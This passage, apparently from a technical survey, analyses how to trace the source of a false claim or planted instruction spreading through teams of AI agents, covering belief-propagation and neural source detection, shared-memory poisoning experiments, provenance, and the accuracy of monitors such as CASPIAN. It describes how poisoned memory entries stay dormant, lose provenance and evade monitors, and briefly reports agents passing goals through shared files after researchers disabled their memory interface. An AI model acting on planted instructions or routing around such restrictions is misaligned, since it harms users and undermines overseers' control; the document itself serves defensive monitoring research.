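Braunstein and Ingrosso combine three rules: an agent that is not the source adopts when the first successful transmission reaches it, each contact with an adopter succeeds with probability β, and each agent's state at the end must match the snapshot. Their algorithm passes tables of probabilities both ways along the links until the tables stop changing. Each table summarises the evidence on one side of a link.

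For the five agents, the algorithm gives a 50% probability that B held the claim before the log began and a 50% probability that it got the claim at 25 seconds. For D, the probabilities are 50% for before the log began and 50% for 22 seconds. The algorithm tracks how adoptions depend on one another, so it counts the message between B and D only once, which makes it exact on trees.

In a network with loops, the same evidence can travel around a loop and be counted again, and the tables may never settle. In tests reported in *Bayesian inference of epidemics on networks via Belief Propagation* (2013), accuracy fell when the tables did not settle. Braunstein and Ingrosso handle such cases by averaging the tables over the repetitions.

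The method can also estimate who passed the item to whom, using only the contacts and the final snapshot. In one simulated outbreak with 718 transmissions, Braunstein and Ingrosso set a cut-off that selected 218 pairs as likely transmissions, and 202 of them were correct. The method still worked well when up to 30% of the recorded states were wrong. This tolerance for errors could help in agent systems, where a monitor can easily mistake a refusal for an adoption.

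Belief propagation also gives each agent its own prior probability of being a source. Braunstein and Ingrosso set this prior so low that two sources were extremely unlikely, but an investigator could raise it. Zhan and colleagues point out that naming one source is not enough when an outbreak had several, and outbreaks with several sources may be common among copies of the same model.

### The Backtracking Network

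The Backtracking Network is a neural network trained on simulated outbreaks to find the source from a snapshot. In *Inferring Patient Zero on Temporal Networks via Graph Neural Networks*, Ru, Moore and colleagues represent each node's final state by three numbers, which show whether it is susceptible, infected or recovered. They represent each link by a row of zeros and ones that marks the time steps with contact.

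In each of several layers, the network then updates each link's numbers using those of the node at one end, and each node's numbers using those of its links. After the last layer, it turns each node's numbers into one score and the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts these steps so that the true source gets a high probability. Ru and colleagues also set the probability to zero for every node that the snapshot shows as never infected.

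Two of Ru and colleagues' five test networks are more like a log of agent messages than physical contact is. One records e-mails at a European research institution, and the other records private messages on an online social network at a Californian university. The outbreaks were still simulated diseases. Ru and colleagues report much better results than simulation matching achieved, but the comparison may have been unfair. Three members of Brack's team criticise it in *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection* (2025) for using only 200 simulations per candidate and for departing from the original method. Ru and colleagues' formula for simulation matching gives a simulated outbreak that is almost nothing like the observed one about 37% of the weight of a perfect match.

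### The November 2026 comparison

In November 2026, Brack and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of these seven methods on temporal networks. They used eight records of contact between people or animals: grooming in a troop of baboons, sensor data from a village in Malawi and an office in France, Bluetooth data from students in Boston and Copenhagen, visits to the same venues in New York and Tokyo, and Escort, a Brazilian record of contacts between sex workers and clients. They did not test the methods on any system of AI agents.

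On each network they simulated outbreaks in which infected nodes could recover and then became immune. They chose β to give reproduction numbers (the average number of others that one case infects when nobody is immune yet) of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Each network had roughly 8,000 to 12,000 test outbreaks, and every node was the source equally often. In the main experiment, the methods had all the contacts, the complete final snapshot, and the correct start time and probabilities, but not the infection times.

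The main measure was top-5 accuracy, the share of outbreaks in which the true source was among a method's five best candidates. The uniform baseline gives equal probability to every candidate that could have reached all the infected nodes in time, so it already benefits from the elimination. These are the percentages at a reproduction number of 2.5, without Monte Carlo mean-field, which mostly did slightly worse than the other two factorised methods:

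| Network | Nodes | Uniform baseline | Steiner tree | Individual-based | Dynamic message passing | Simulation matching | Backtracking Network | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baboons | 19 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 68.0 | 75.5 |
| Malawi | 82 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 36.4 | 43.0 | 39.1 | 49.7 | 42.6 |
| Boston | 87 | 40.3 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| Office | 91 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 47.7 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
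| New York | 508 | 85.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Copenhagen | 676 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 42.7 | 47.6 | 45.4 |
| Tokyo | 886 | 76.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 87.3 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Escort | 2,133 | 69.4 | 91.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

Across all three reproduction numbers, either belief propagation or the Backtracking Network came first in 23 of the 24 settings. But belief propagation was no better than dynamic message passing in Malawi, Boston and Copenhagen in the table above. The Backtracking Network did poorly on the baboon network, the closest in size to a typical agent team. It had only 100 training outbreaks per node, and in a separate experiment it improved more than any other method when given more training outbreaks.

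### Why was Escort so much easier than Copenhagen?

The difference probably comes from density rather than outbreak size, since the average outbreak infected about 280 people in both networks. The Copenhagen record has 218,250 contacts among 676 students, and Escort has 6,486 among 2,133 people. With so many contacts in Copenhagen, almost any student could have reached the others in time. The transmission probability per contact also differed, at 1.7% in Copenhagen and 70% in Escort. When most contacts transmit, whom a given source will infect is largely predictable from the log, but chance matters much more when few do.

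Agent teams can be as dense as Copenhagen, but the transmission probabilities that Xie and colleagues estimated are closer to Escort's. With many messages and a high β, every agent soon adopts the claim, and a late snapshot reveals very little about the source. Escort's 99.2% is therefore a poor guide to what an investigator could achieve in a busy group chat.

Many of the outbreaks were also trivial. At a reproduction number of 1.5, between 20% and 47% never left the source, depending on the network, and 57% to 74% infected at most five nodes, so every method scored perfectly on them. Even at 2.5, 36% of the Copenhagen outbreaks never spread. Excluding these would lower the baseline there from 42.1% to about 10%, and the best method from 47.6% to about 18%. In Escort, the baseline would be about 62% and the best method about 99%.

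### Are the probabilities trustworthy?

Top-5 accuracy depends only on the ranking. An investigator deciding whether to shut down an agent also needs the probabilities to be right. A method is calibrated if about 70% of the candidates to which it gives a probability of 70% are the source.

Brack and colleagues used the Brier score, which penalises poor calibration but also rewards methods for separating the source from the other candidates. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each candidate's probability and its correct value, which is 1 for the true source and 0 for every other candidate. It ranges from 0, for complete certainty about the true source, to 2, for complete certainty about a wrong candidate.

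In the five-agent example, giving B and D 50% each scores 0.5 whichever of them was the source. With β = 0.1, the factorised likelihood gives B 91% and D 9%. That scores 0.02 if B was the source and 1.65 if D was, or 0.83 on average. Ignoring the log and giving all five agents 20% would score 0.80, slightly better than 0.83.

The same thing happened in the comparison, where the three factorised methods put most of their probability on one or a few nodes and sometimes had worse Brier scores than the uniform baseline. Simulation matching had comparatively good Brier scores despite its weak rankings. Belief propagation and the Backtracking Network were relatively well calibrated, but the simulated outbreaks followed the spreading model that the methods assumed. These two methods could also be overconfident with real agents that need several endorsements or reword a claim.

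### Missing states and wrong start times

Brack and colleagues also hid part of the snapshot on the four smallest networks, with a reproduction number of about 2. The factorised methods got much worse as soon as some states were missing, although they partly recovered when very few were visible. Belief propagation and the Backtracking Network still performed well, except that belief propagation got worse quickly on the Malawi network. Simulation matching became competitive with these two methods when only a few states were visible, probably because a simulation can match a few states exactly much more often than it can match a whole snapshot.

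A wrong start time reduced accuracy more than wrong probabilities did. When the assumed start was off by up to 8–10% of the outbreak's length, the two best methods became significantly less accurate on the Malawi and office data. In the five-agent log, for example, an investigator who wrongly believed that the claim entered at 24 seconds would rule out B's message at 22 seconds, and D would appear to be the only possible source.

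Some methods allow for an unknown start time. Lokhov and colleagues try different start times and choose the one with the highest likelihood summed over all candidate sources. Antulov-Fantulin and colleagues start their simulations at random times within the plausible range. In their tests on the Brazilian record, the start was uncertain by 50 days in either direction, and the best candidate was the source or one of its direct contacts in about 60% of outbreaks.

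Errors in β had little effect in the comparison, but the errors tested were small and changed the reproduction number only from 2 to about 1.9 or 2.1. Agent teams differ in β by much more than that.

### What do the methods cost to run?

On the Copenhagen network, one run of belief propagation took about 25 seconds. The Backtracking Network took roughly 10 hours to train, but then processed the roughly 10,000 test snapshots in a few minutes. Belief propagation took 69 hours to process them. The Backtracking Network is therefore faster for repeated investigations of the same contacts. But each incident in an agent team comes with a new log, so belief propagation will usually be the better choice. A typical team is also much smaller than the Copenhagen network, although its log may be long.

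### Adding adoption times to the log

An investigator who has adoption times as well as a log has options the comparison didn't test. Rozenshtein and colleagues designed their Steiner-tree method for dated reports of infection, but Brack and colleagues had to leave out the dates when they tested it. The method in *Reconstructing a cascade from temporal observations* (2018) also uses known adoption times and doesn't assume a spreading model.

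Suppose E had sent D one more message, at 15 seconds. The log and a snapshot would then be consistent with E being the source, because the claim could have gone from E to D at 15 seconds, to B at 25, and then to A and C. But E's recorded adoption time is 30 seconds, and it should have been 15 or earlier if the message at 15 had contained the claim. The adoption time therefore rules E out again, unless the monitor missed the claim in that message.

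## What goes wrong when agents share memory or retrieval sources?

The message log rules out A, C and E as the source only if the claim travelled in messages. Many teams also have a shared store, which is a memory, document collection or file area that several agents read, and a claim can spread through it without any messages. The claim may even come from a web page that an automatic process copies into the store, with no agent involved.

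When three agents take a claim from the same document (a common exposure), their adoption times form a sequence that can look like transmission, even though none of them passed the claim to another. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, describes two students, Cam and Sam, who move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants then replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly, and Sam does so only after several months. Anyone who knew only that they were friends and when each gained weight might conclude that Cam had influenced Sam.

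How the claim reached the agents determines what would have stopped the cascade. If one agent passed it to another, isolating the first agent early enough would have protected the second, but if both read it in the same document, isolating one would not have protected the other.

A shared store can violate five assumptions that most of the earlier methods make: the cascade has one source, it spreads only along known links, transmissions are independent, delays are short and similar, and agents adopt a message soon after exposure.

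### A route that the map leaves out

In the five-agent tree, a claim takes three messages to get from E to A. Through a shared store, a claim can get from any agent to any other with one write and one read. Distance on the message map then no longer predicts which agents adopt the claim first, and an agent at the centre of the adopters is no more likely to be the source than one at the edge.

A shared store also makes it harder to rule out candidates. C was ruled out because it sent no messages, but it becomes a candidate again if it could have written to the store before the others read it. Every outside input to the store is also a candidate.

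### Three agents read the same document

Suppose the store keeps an access log, which shows that E read a document containing the false claim at 30 seconds, A at 40 and C at 41. These are exactly the times when they adopted the claim. The Gaussian estimator, which did not take the store into account, picked D as the source with near certainty.

To compare the two explanations, assume that each read leads to adoption at once with probability 0.8. For D, we can take the probability that the Gaussian model gives to the observed differences of 10 and 11 seconds, to the nearest second:

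```
store:  0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8               = 0.512
D:      exp(−0.15 / 2) / (2π × √80)   = 0.0165
ratio:  0.512 / 0.0165                ≈ 31
```

Here 0.15 is D's Q from the earlier table and 80 is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The three observed times are about 31 times as probable if the source was the store as they are if it was D. The estimator gave D a probability near 1 because it compared only the five agents and left out the store, which explains the times better. Even with a prior of only 5% for the store and 19% for each agent, the store's posterior would be 89%.

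B and D also adopted the claim. They could have got it from the readers, since the message log records a message from E to D at 45 seconds and one from A to B at 50 seconds.

The 0.8 is an illustrative assumption, like the ten-second delay, and the ratio depends on it. If fewer than about 25% of reads led to adoption, D's figure would be higher than the store's. Both figures may also be too high. D's figure covers only the differences between the times, so the claim can start at whatever moment fits best. If the claim was equally likely to start at any second of a given minute, D's figure falls to 0.00028. The store's figure assumes that agents adopt the claim as soon as they read it. If adoption was equally likely in each of the ten seconds from the read onwards, the store's figure falls to 0.0005. With both corrections, the store's figure is only about twice D's, and a 5% prior becomes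 a posterior of 33% instead of 89%.

### When nobody logs the reads

The store fit well in this comparison because the logged reads matched the adoption times. Without a read log, an investigator can assume reads at whatever times fit. If the three agents had adopted at 3, 17 and 58 seconds, a hidden store with reads at those same times would again give a probability of 0.51. A hidden store can fit any pattern of times, including that of a cascade that spread through messages, so timing alone can never rule it out.

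A fairer comparison also accounts for how probable the read times are. If each agent's read was equally likely to fall in any second of the minute, the hidden store gives these three timings a probability of about two in a million, and D is 116 times as probable. But this result depends on a guess about when agents read. If they all open the store when they start a task, and started at about the same time, the hidden store becomes much more plausible.

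Such gaps in the record arise easily because the software around an agent often retrieves memories automatically, as Leong (2026) points out in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. The agent's log of tool calls then omits the read unless the software records retrieval as a separate event, which current telemetry standards allow.

Agents can share a store that nobody meant to create. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined test setups that run many agents in parallel and found several places where the agents could affect one another. In one setup, separate attempts at a task could overwrite each other's files in a shared workspace. In another, agents had separate browser sessions but used the same accounts on the same web applications, so one agent could in principle find what another had left there. If one store is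 closed, agents may also use another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which some agents passed on their goals through shared files after researchers disabled the memory interface.

Ogburn discusses correcting for a shared environment by comparing people only with others in the same community. This works if the communities are clearly separated and known, which they often aren't. An investigator of AI agents is usually better off, because access permissions show which agents can read which store, although they don't cover accidental stores.

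### Claims that wait for the right question

Agents rarely read a whole store. In a typical retrieval system, an embedding model turns the agent's query and every stored entry into lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gives the score of an entry m for a query q as

```
score(q, m) = w(m) × cos(v_q, v_m)
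```

where v_q and v_m are the two vectors, their cosine measures how closely they align, and w(m) is a weight for the entry's importance. Conventional systems set every weight to one. Only the K entries with the highest scores enter the agent's context.

Exposure therefore depends on the query and on everything else in the store. Suppose K is three, and three other entries score higher than the false claim for A's query. A will not retrieve the claim, however often it repeats that query. If someone deletes one of those entries, or A rewords the query so that the claim moves up one place, A will retrieve it on the next attempt.

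Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured the gap between storing an item and retrieving it. They had an agent work through a series of tasks in separate sessions and planted a harmful instruction in something it read in the first session. In the hardest condition, the agent's memory already held about 50 conversations on other subjects. Four of the five memory systems stored the instruction in over 95% of runs, but the five systems returned it in only 5% to 44% of later sessions. Letta, one of the five, returned it in 56% of later sessions without the older conversations and 8% with them.

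Retrieving the instruction did not guarantee that the agent would act on it either. The agent acted on it in 5.3% of later sessions with Memora, the system that returned the instruction most often, and in 1.5% with Graphiti. If the chance were the same in every session, the agent would take an average of 19 sessions to act on it with Memora and 65 with Graphiti. The standard deviation of such a wait is about equal to its mean, whereas the Gaussian example assumed a standard deviation of one fifth of the mean.

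These experiments followed one agent through many sessions, but several agents that query one store for different tasks should show the same variation. An agent's adoption time then mostly reflects when it first asked a question close enough to the claim, which may be much older. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes stored items that stay dormant until a later conversation retrieves them. An investigator who searches only the hour before the first adoption could easily miss the entry. A useful read log also has to list the entries each query returned, because a query doesn't show an agent everything in the store.

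### Readers of one document are not independent

Whatever happens to a shared document affects all its readers. Suppose an automatic clean-up has a 50% chance of deleting a document before anyone opens it, and that if it survives, each reader independently has an 80% chance of adopting its claim. Each reader then has a 40% chance of adopting the claim overall. Treating three readers as independent would give a 6.4% probability that all of them adopt it, but the correct figure is 25.6%, because the document survives for all three or for none. The factorised methods wrongly assume the same kind of independence for messages.

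The dependence grows stronger when agents copy what they retrieve. An agent that retrieves a claim may save it again in its own words, and the next reader finds two entries that appear to support each other. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* warns that stored errors can resurface this way and look like corroboration.

Yang and colleagues distinguished the entries that the first session wrote from later copies. In a simpler condition, with tasks from one domain and no older conversations, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one copy, depending on the memory system. An investigator who traces such a copy to the session that wrote it will find only a session that repeated the instruction, and the original entry will stay in the store.

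### How much arrives from outside the network?

The same problem arises on Twitter, where people share links from other users' posts and links they found on news sites, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, Myers, Zhu and Leskovec (2012) simulated adopters chosen at random from the Twitter network, with no influence between them. Once 10% of users had adopted, about 30% of the adoptions looked like diffusion, because the user happened to follow an earlier adopter. In a group chat where every agent reads every other agent's messages, all random adoptions after the first would look like diffusion.

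Their model separates exposure from adoption. A user can be exposed by someone they follow, a random delay after that person posts the link, or by an outside source whose activity rises and falls over time. An exposure curve gives the probability of adopting right after the first exposure, the second and so on. It rises to a peak and then declines as the link becomes stale. The algorithm estimates the outside activity with the exposure curve held fixed, then estimates the curve with the outside activity held fixed, and repeats these steps until both estimates converge.

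Myers and colleagues fitted the model to 18,186 web addresses that users posted in January 2011. Averaged over these addresses, 71% of exposures came from inside the network and 29% from outside. The outside share was 47% for political news and 18% for entertainment. The first few adopters of a link had almost always found it outside Twitter, so the typical cascade had several entry points, and the earliest adopter was only one of them.

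The method does not transfer easily to a team of agents. It needs dozens of adopters per item, and it assumes the outside source is equally likely to reach everyone. With a shared store, that likelihood depends on each agent's access and queries.

### The same error from the same model

Agents can also agree without sharing a document or exchanging messages, because they run on the same base model and make the same mistake. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, analyse the same problem among people. In their example, Joey jumps off a bridge, and then his friend Ian does too. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both seek thrills, or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

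Suppose an unobserved trait affects both who becomes friends and how people behave, and that Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's behaviour can be evidence that he has the trait, their friendship then makes it more likely that Ian has it too, and the trait affects what Ian does. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. Shalizi and Thomas prove that researchers cannot separate influence from the effect of such a trait by observation alone, however much data they have, unless they make strong assumptions about the process.

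A shared base model is only analogous to such a trait. The investigator usually knows which model each agent runs on, but not whether that model is prone to this particular error. If it is, each agent will make the error when it reaches the step that provokes it, so the adoption times will follow the schedule of the work. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of a model chose matching branch names, which shows that copies can agree on a harmless choice, but not how often they share a false belief.

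Shalizi and Thomas mention a partial remedy that Elwert and Christakis used in 2008, which is to compare a friend's apparent influence with that of a third person who shares the trait but could not have had any influence. This is much easier with AI agents, because an investigator can start fresh copies of the model with the same instructions and task but without the team's messages or store. If none of 20 fresh copies makes the error, the error rate is at most 14% with 95% confidence, and the chance that five agents all made it independently is below 0.01%. If 12 of the 20 make it, that chance rises to about 8%, and there may have been no cascade.

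### The probability that an adoption had no parent

A Hawkes process puts a number on the possibility that an adoption came from outside the recorded cascade. In this model, every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Lee, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *The Hawkes Hypergraph Copy Model*, give the rate at time t as

```
λ(t) = μ + Σ αβ × exp(−β × (t − t_l))
```

where the sum runs over all earlier events l. The background rate μ covers events that no earlier event triggered. Each event triggers α others on average, after an average delay of 1/β. If the events are adoptions, the probability that adoption k had no parent among the recorded ones is the background's share of the total rate at that moment:

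```
P(no parent) = μ / (μ + Σ αβ × exp(−β × (t_k − t_l)))
```

*On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) used such shares to estimate which web community had caused others to post an image. Its background covered images that people posted for the first time and images they had seen on a site outside the model. In the five-agent team, the background would cover a document in the store, an error the agent made by itself, and a message from B or D, whose adoption times are missing.

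Suppose each adoption triggers an average of one more, with an average delay of ten seconds, and the background produces one adoption every 100 seconds. E adopted first, so its adoption must have come from the background. A has no parent with probability 21%, and its parent is E with probability 79%. C has no parent with probability 7%, and its parent is A with probability 68% or E with probability 25%.

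The figure for A as C's parent shows how little information the method uses, since A and C cannot message each other and A sent nothing before C adopted. Lee and colleagues note that timestamps alone support only weak attribution, and they improve it by also using who took part in each event. In e-mail, for instance, a reply usually keeps most of the recipients of the message it answers, so their method gives more credit to an earlier e-mail with a similar recipient list.

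The probability that A had no parent also depends heavily on the background rate. It would be 3% if the rate were ten times lower and 73% if it were ten times higher. Three adoptions are far too few to estimate the rate, so it has to come from other evidence, such as the test with fresh copies. *Modeling peer and external influence in online social networks* (2016) assumes a similar exponential decay and labels each adoption in a referendum campaign as due to either peer or external influence. With so few adoptions, such a label would hide the uncertainty.

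A read log helps because the background rate can vary over time. If the rate rises to 0.8 per second whenever an agent reads the document, the probability that no recorded adopter was the parent becomes 96% for A and 87% for C. So far, researchers have fitted these models to data on people, e-mails and states in conflict, but not to cascades among AI agents.

### Putting documents on the map

A more direct fix is to add the store to the network, with each version of a document as a node. Each write adds a link from the agent to the version it wrote, and each read adds a link from the version to the agent that read it. The rule about time-respecting paths then applies to reads and writes as well as messages.

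Suppose the store's history adds these entries to the team's message log:

```
12 s   B writes version 1
15 s   B reads version 1
24 s   automatic import from a web page creates version 2
30 s   E reads version 2
40 s   A reads version 2
41 s   C reads version 2
```

Only version 2 contains the claim. E, A and C could have read it there, and then E could have passed it to D at 45 seconds and A to B at 50 seconds. One entry through the web page accounts for all five adoptions. B and D, the only candidates based on the message log alone, now appear to be the last two agents to adopt the claim. Either could still be a source, but only if the claim entered twice, because neither of them put it into version 2.

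The document's versions have to be separate nodes here. If the document were a single node, B's read at 15 seconds would look like an exposure, and B's earlier write would make B look like the author of the claim.

Each version also needs links to the material it was made from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that when a memory system summarises what an agent has read, the summary can lose its source but still appear authoritative. A reader of the summary may mistake a stranger's instruction for the team's own policy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes protocols with content-addressable provenance, which identify an item by its content. Any change to the text gives it a new identifier, so nobody can replace one version with another unnoticed.

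### Allowing for more than one source

The likelihood methods can allow for more than one source if the candidate set includes combinations of agents and inputs. Leaving the store aside, suppose the claim entered the five-agent team at both B and E, perhaps because both found the same web page. E adopts it independently at 30 seconds, and A and C get it from B. If each entry could have happened at any second of the minute, the probability of the three adoption times is about 0.00004 under this pair, against 0.00028 under D alone. This favors D by only seven to one, before allowing for how rare double entries are.

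Allowing more sources makes it easier to fit any set of times. If every adopter can be its own source, every pattern fits perfectly, as happened with the hidden store. The prior therefore has to penalize each additional source, and the size of the penalty depends on the team. Two agents that search the web for the same task may well find the same false page, whereas two attackers are unlikely to attack on the same afternoon. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of sources. A team of 45 agents has 990 possible pairs of sources and 14,190 possible trios.

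### Tracing an item through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reconstructed such a spread among AI agents. In its three largest simulations, each of 30 people had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message one another, so an item could spread only through files that one assistant wrote and another later read. The researchers planted a harmful item in three files that different assistants held at the start. They ran each simulation with four language models, for 12 runs in total.

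They represented file versions, reads and writes as nodes and links, as described above. An assistant's adoption time was the first step at which it saved the item to memory or wrote a file that contained it. The researchers took its parent to be the assistant that wrote the last relevant file it read before adopting. A file was relevant if it came from an assistant that had already adopted the item or was one of the planted files.

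A language model had checked the parent file in 24 cases and found the item in 23. This supports the rule, but a file can contain the item without being the one that led the reader to adopt it. Competing files seem to have been rare. Of the 286 adopters that did not start with a planted file, 256 had previously read no file known to contain the item. Since nobody had checked every file, the true number may be lower.

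The adoption times mostly reflected the task schedule. Assistants acted only when their users gave them a task, and the step of an assistant's first task correlated with its adoption time at 0.96. Assistants whose files had many readers tended to adopt earlier, but they also got their first tasks earlier. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually adopted. So a method that treats early adoption as a sign of closeness to the source would tend to pick assistants with early turns.

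The delay between a file being written and infecting a reader varied widely. It was typically three steps, but one file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. In another run, the spread from one planted file stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants. An investigator who looked during the pause could have concluded that the spread from that file had ended.

In one run, the first assistant to read a planted file never adopted the item. Three others later read the same file and adopted it. They and the 22 assistants that got the item from them, directly or indirectly, made up 25 of the run's 28 adopters. A search for one original adopter would fail here because the three got the item from the file, not from one another. If the map includes the file, all three can be traced back to it.

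In 10 of the 12 runs, one planted file accounted for more than half of the adopters. The leading file could change during a run, and in one run it changed three times. The researchers knew the three planted files in advance and did not test whether a method could work out how many there were. A method that reports only one source would probably name the dominant file, and the other two would stay in circulation.

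## How accurately do existing monitors name the originating agent?

A monitor built for AI agents can read records of messages, memory and tool use, which epidemiologists never have. The developers of three such monitors, CASPIAN, PropGuard and GUARDIAN, tested them on teams of language-model agents. Only CASPIAN has published percentages for how often it names the right agent, 86.0% in its best setting and 72.8% in its worst. These figures look less impressive given which cascades they cover and how often a simple guess would have been right.

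### Transfer entropy

CASPIAN uses a version of transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one process helps to predict another. Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), because simpler measures cannot tell information that two systems exchange from information that they share through a common history or common inputs. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

```
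TE(X → Y) = I(Y_now ; X_past | Y_past)
```

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The bar means that we already know Y's past, so the measure excludes anything that past alone predicts.

A shared input can still make one agent appear to influence another. Suppose a shared file shows a new random "yes" or "no" every turn, which E copies at once and A copies one turn later. E's last output then predicts A's next one perfectly, while A's own past doesn't help at all, so the transfer entropy from E to A is one bit even though E has not influenced A. *Estimating Conditional Transfer Entropy in Time Series* (2020) describes the usual remedy, conditional transfer entropy, which also takes the third process as known. In this example the third process is the file. Once we know what it showed, E's output adds no information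 about A's next one, so the conditional transfer entropy is zero.

Transfer entropy can also miss or misattribute joint influence. Suppose an agent reopens a task whenever exactly one of its two reviewers objects, and each reviewer objects at random half the time. Neither decision alone helps predict the outcome, so the transfer entropy from each reviewer is zero, although the two together determine it. *Information Flows?* (2015) discusses such cases, and others in which transfer entropy attributes to one process information that only two together can supply. This matters for agents that adopt a claim only after several teammates have endorsed it.

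### From a log to a matrix of influence

CASPIAN first turns log entries into events, each with a sender, a receiver and a channel (messages, memory, tools or execution). A memory event links the agent that wrote an item to an agent that reads it. The execution channel holds runtime data such as response times, token use and errors. A post in a group chat becomes a separate event for every agent that can read it.

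CASPIAN then represents each event as a short list of numbers. For sender i, receiver j and channel c, it estimates

```
A_t(i, j, c) ∝ I(u_i(t) ; v_j(t) | h_j(t−1))
```

where u_i(t) describes what the sender did in turn t, v_j(t) describes what the receiver did in that turn, and h_j(t−1) is a running average of the receiver's earlier behaviour on the channel. The score is high when the sender's activity explains something about the receiver that the receiver's own history does not.

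To compute this quickly, CASPIAN treats the numbers as normally distributed after ranking them. If each agent's behaviour were a single number, the formula would reduce to

```
I = −½ × log2(1 − ρ²)
```

where ρ is the correlation that remains between sender and receiver once we remove what the history predicts. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits and one of 0.8 gives 0.74 bits. A team that has been running for only a few turns offers very few observations for estimating such correlations, so CASPIAN pulls the estimates towards a default to keep them stable.

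Venkatesh and colleagues call their measure a form of conditional transfer entropy, but the formula conditions only on the receiver's own history, not on other agents or shared documents. A common input can therefore still look like influence. If two agents copy the shared file in the same turn, and one also messages the other in that turn, as teammates on one task often do, the measure would attribute the match to the sender.

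The formula also compares sender and receiver within the same turn, whereas ordinary transfer entropy compares the sender's past with the receiver's present. The direction of influence therefore comes from the log of who sent what to whom. If an item passes from D to B and on to A within one turn, the matrix does not show which step came first. CASPIAN uses time only as the order of turns, except for response times in seconds on the execution channel, so its results don't show whether the delay-based estimators from epidemiology would work on agents.

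### How CASPIAN picks the origin

CASPIAN adds up the four channels to get a matrix with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. At every turn, it checks the matrix for three conditions: a measure of amplification is above 1, the largest singular value (the most the matrix can magnify a signal) has risen since the last turn, and the spectral gap has shrunk. The spectral gap, also computed from the matrix, stays high during ordinary work and falls as the agents' behaviour becomes more tightly coupled. The first turn that meets all three conditions is the onset.

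CASPIAN declares a cascade immediately if the pattern of influence has also changed abruptly or spread across several channels, and if strong enough links connect the agents. Otherwise it waits for 1/(spectral gap) turns, rounded up (four turns for a gap of 0.3). It then declares a cascade only if the three conditions hold in at least half of those turns and at least one abrupt change or spread across channels occurs.

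Once it has declared a cascade, CASPIAN goes back to the matrix at onset and names the agent with the largest row total:

```
origin = the agent i with the largest Σ A(i, j)
```

It also identifies an amplifier, the agent that sends the most influence relative to what it receives, and a bridge, an agent that sends and receives a lot of influence.

### The test on 2,908 traces

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on two collections of attacks. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks for teams that work in fields such as law and finance. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides attacks designed to spread from agent to agent. Venkatesh and colleagues used 327 scenarios from ACIArena, which combine 69 mathematics and coding tasks with only eight different attacks. The combined set had 727 scenarios, 558 of them with an attack. Running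 each scenario in four frameworks for building agent teams produced 2,908 traces.

The CASPIAN paper counts an answer as correct if it names as the origin the agent that received the first malicious instruction, poisoned memory item or malicious tool. CASPIAN cannot identify a poisoned web page or document as the origin because its matrix has rows only for agents.

They reported the accuracy of these names for three of the frameworks:

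| Benchmark | Framework | Correct origin | Mean reciprocal rank | Lag in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS | AutoGen | 86.0% | 0.911 | 1.5 |
| TAMAS | CrewAI | 79.4% | 0.876 | 1.7 |
| TAMAS | LLM Debate | 74.3% | 0.826 | 2.4 |
| ACIArena | AutoGen | 83.2% | 0.872 | 1.8 |
| ACIArena | CrewAI | 78.9% | 0.845 | 2.1 |
| ACIArena | LLM Debate | 72.8% | 0.802 | 2.7 |

The lag is the average number of turns from the onset until CASPIAN confirms the cascade and names its origin. A debate in ACIArena's own set-up lasts at most three turns, so a lag of 2.7 would leave almost no time to act. CASPIAN's plots follow cascades for ten turns after the attack, so its debates were probably longer, or it counted turns differently. CASPIAN named the origin, amplifier and bridge all correctly in only 33% to 51% of cases.

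Each TAMAS figure is based on at most 300 cascades, and each ACIArena figure on at most 258. Chance alone could therefore move the 86.0% by about four percentage points in either direction and the 72.8% by about five.

The real uncertainty is larger because these scores cover only successful cascades, at the time CASPIAN detected them, and leave out failed attacks and false alarms. In practice, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. With a threshold that produces false alarms in 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected about 87% of the TAMAS attacks in AutoGen. If one run in 100 contained an attack, 10,000 runs would produce about 87 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Even if CASPIAN named the right agent in 86% of the correct alarms, only about 13% of the agents it named would be the origin of an attack.

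### How good would a guess be?

TAMAS uses teams of four agents. In ACIArena, an AutoGen team has two agents, a debate team has four (three debaters and one that combines their answers) and a MetaGPT team has five. If CASPIAN's tests had used the same team sizes, picking an agent at random would be right 25% of the time on TAMAS and 50% of the time on ACIArena with AutoGen.

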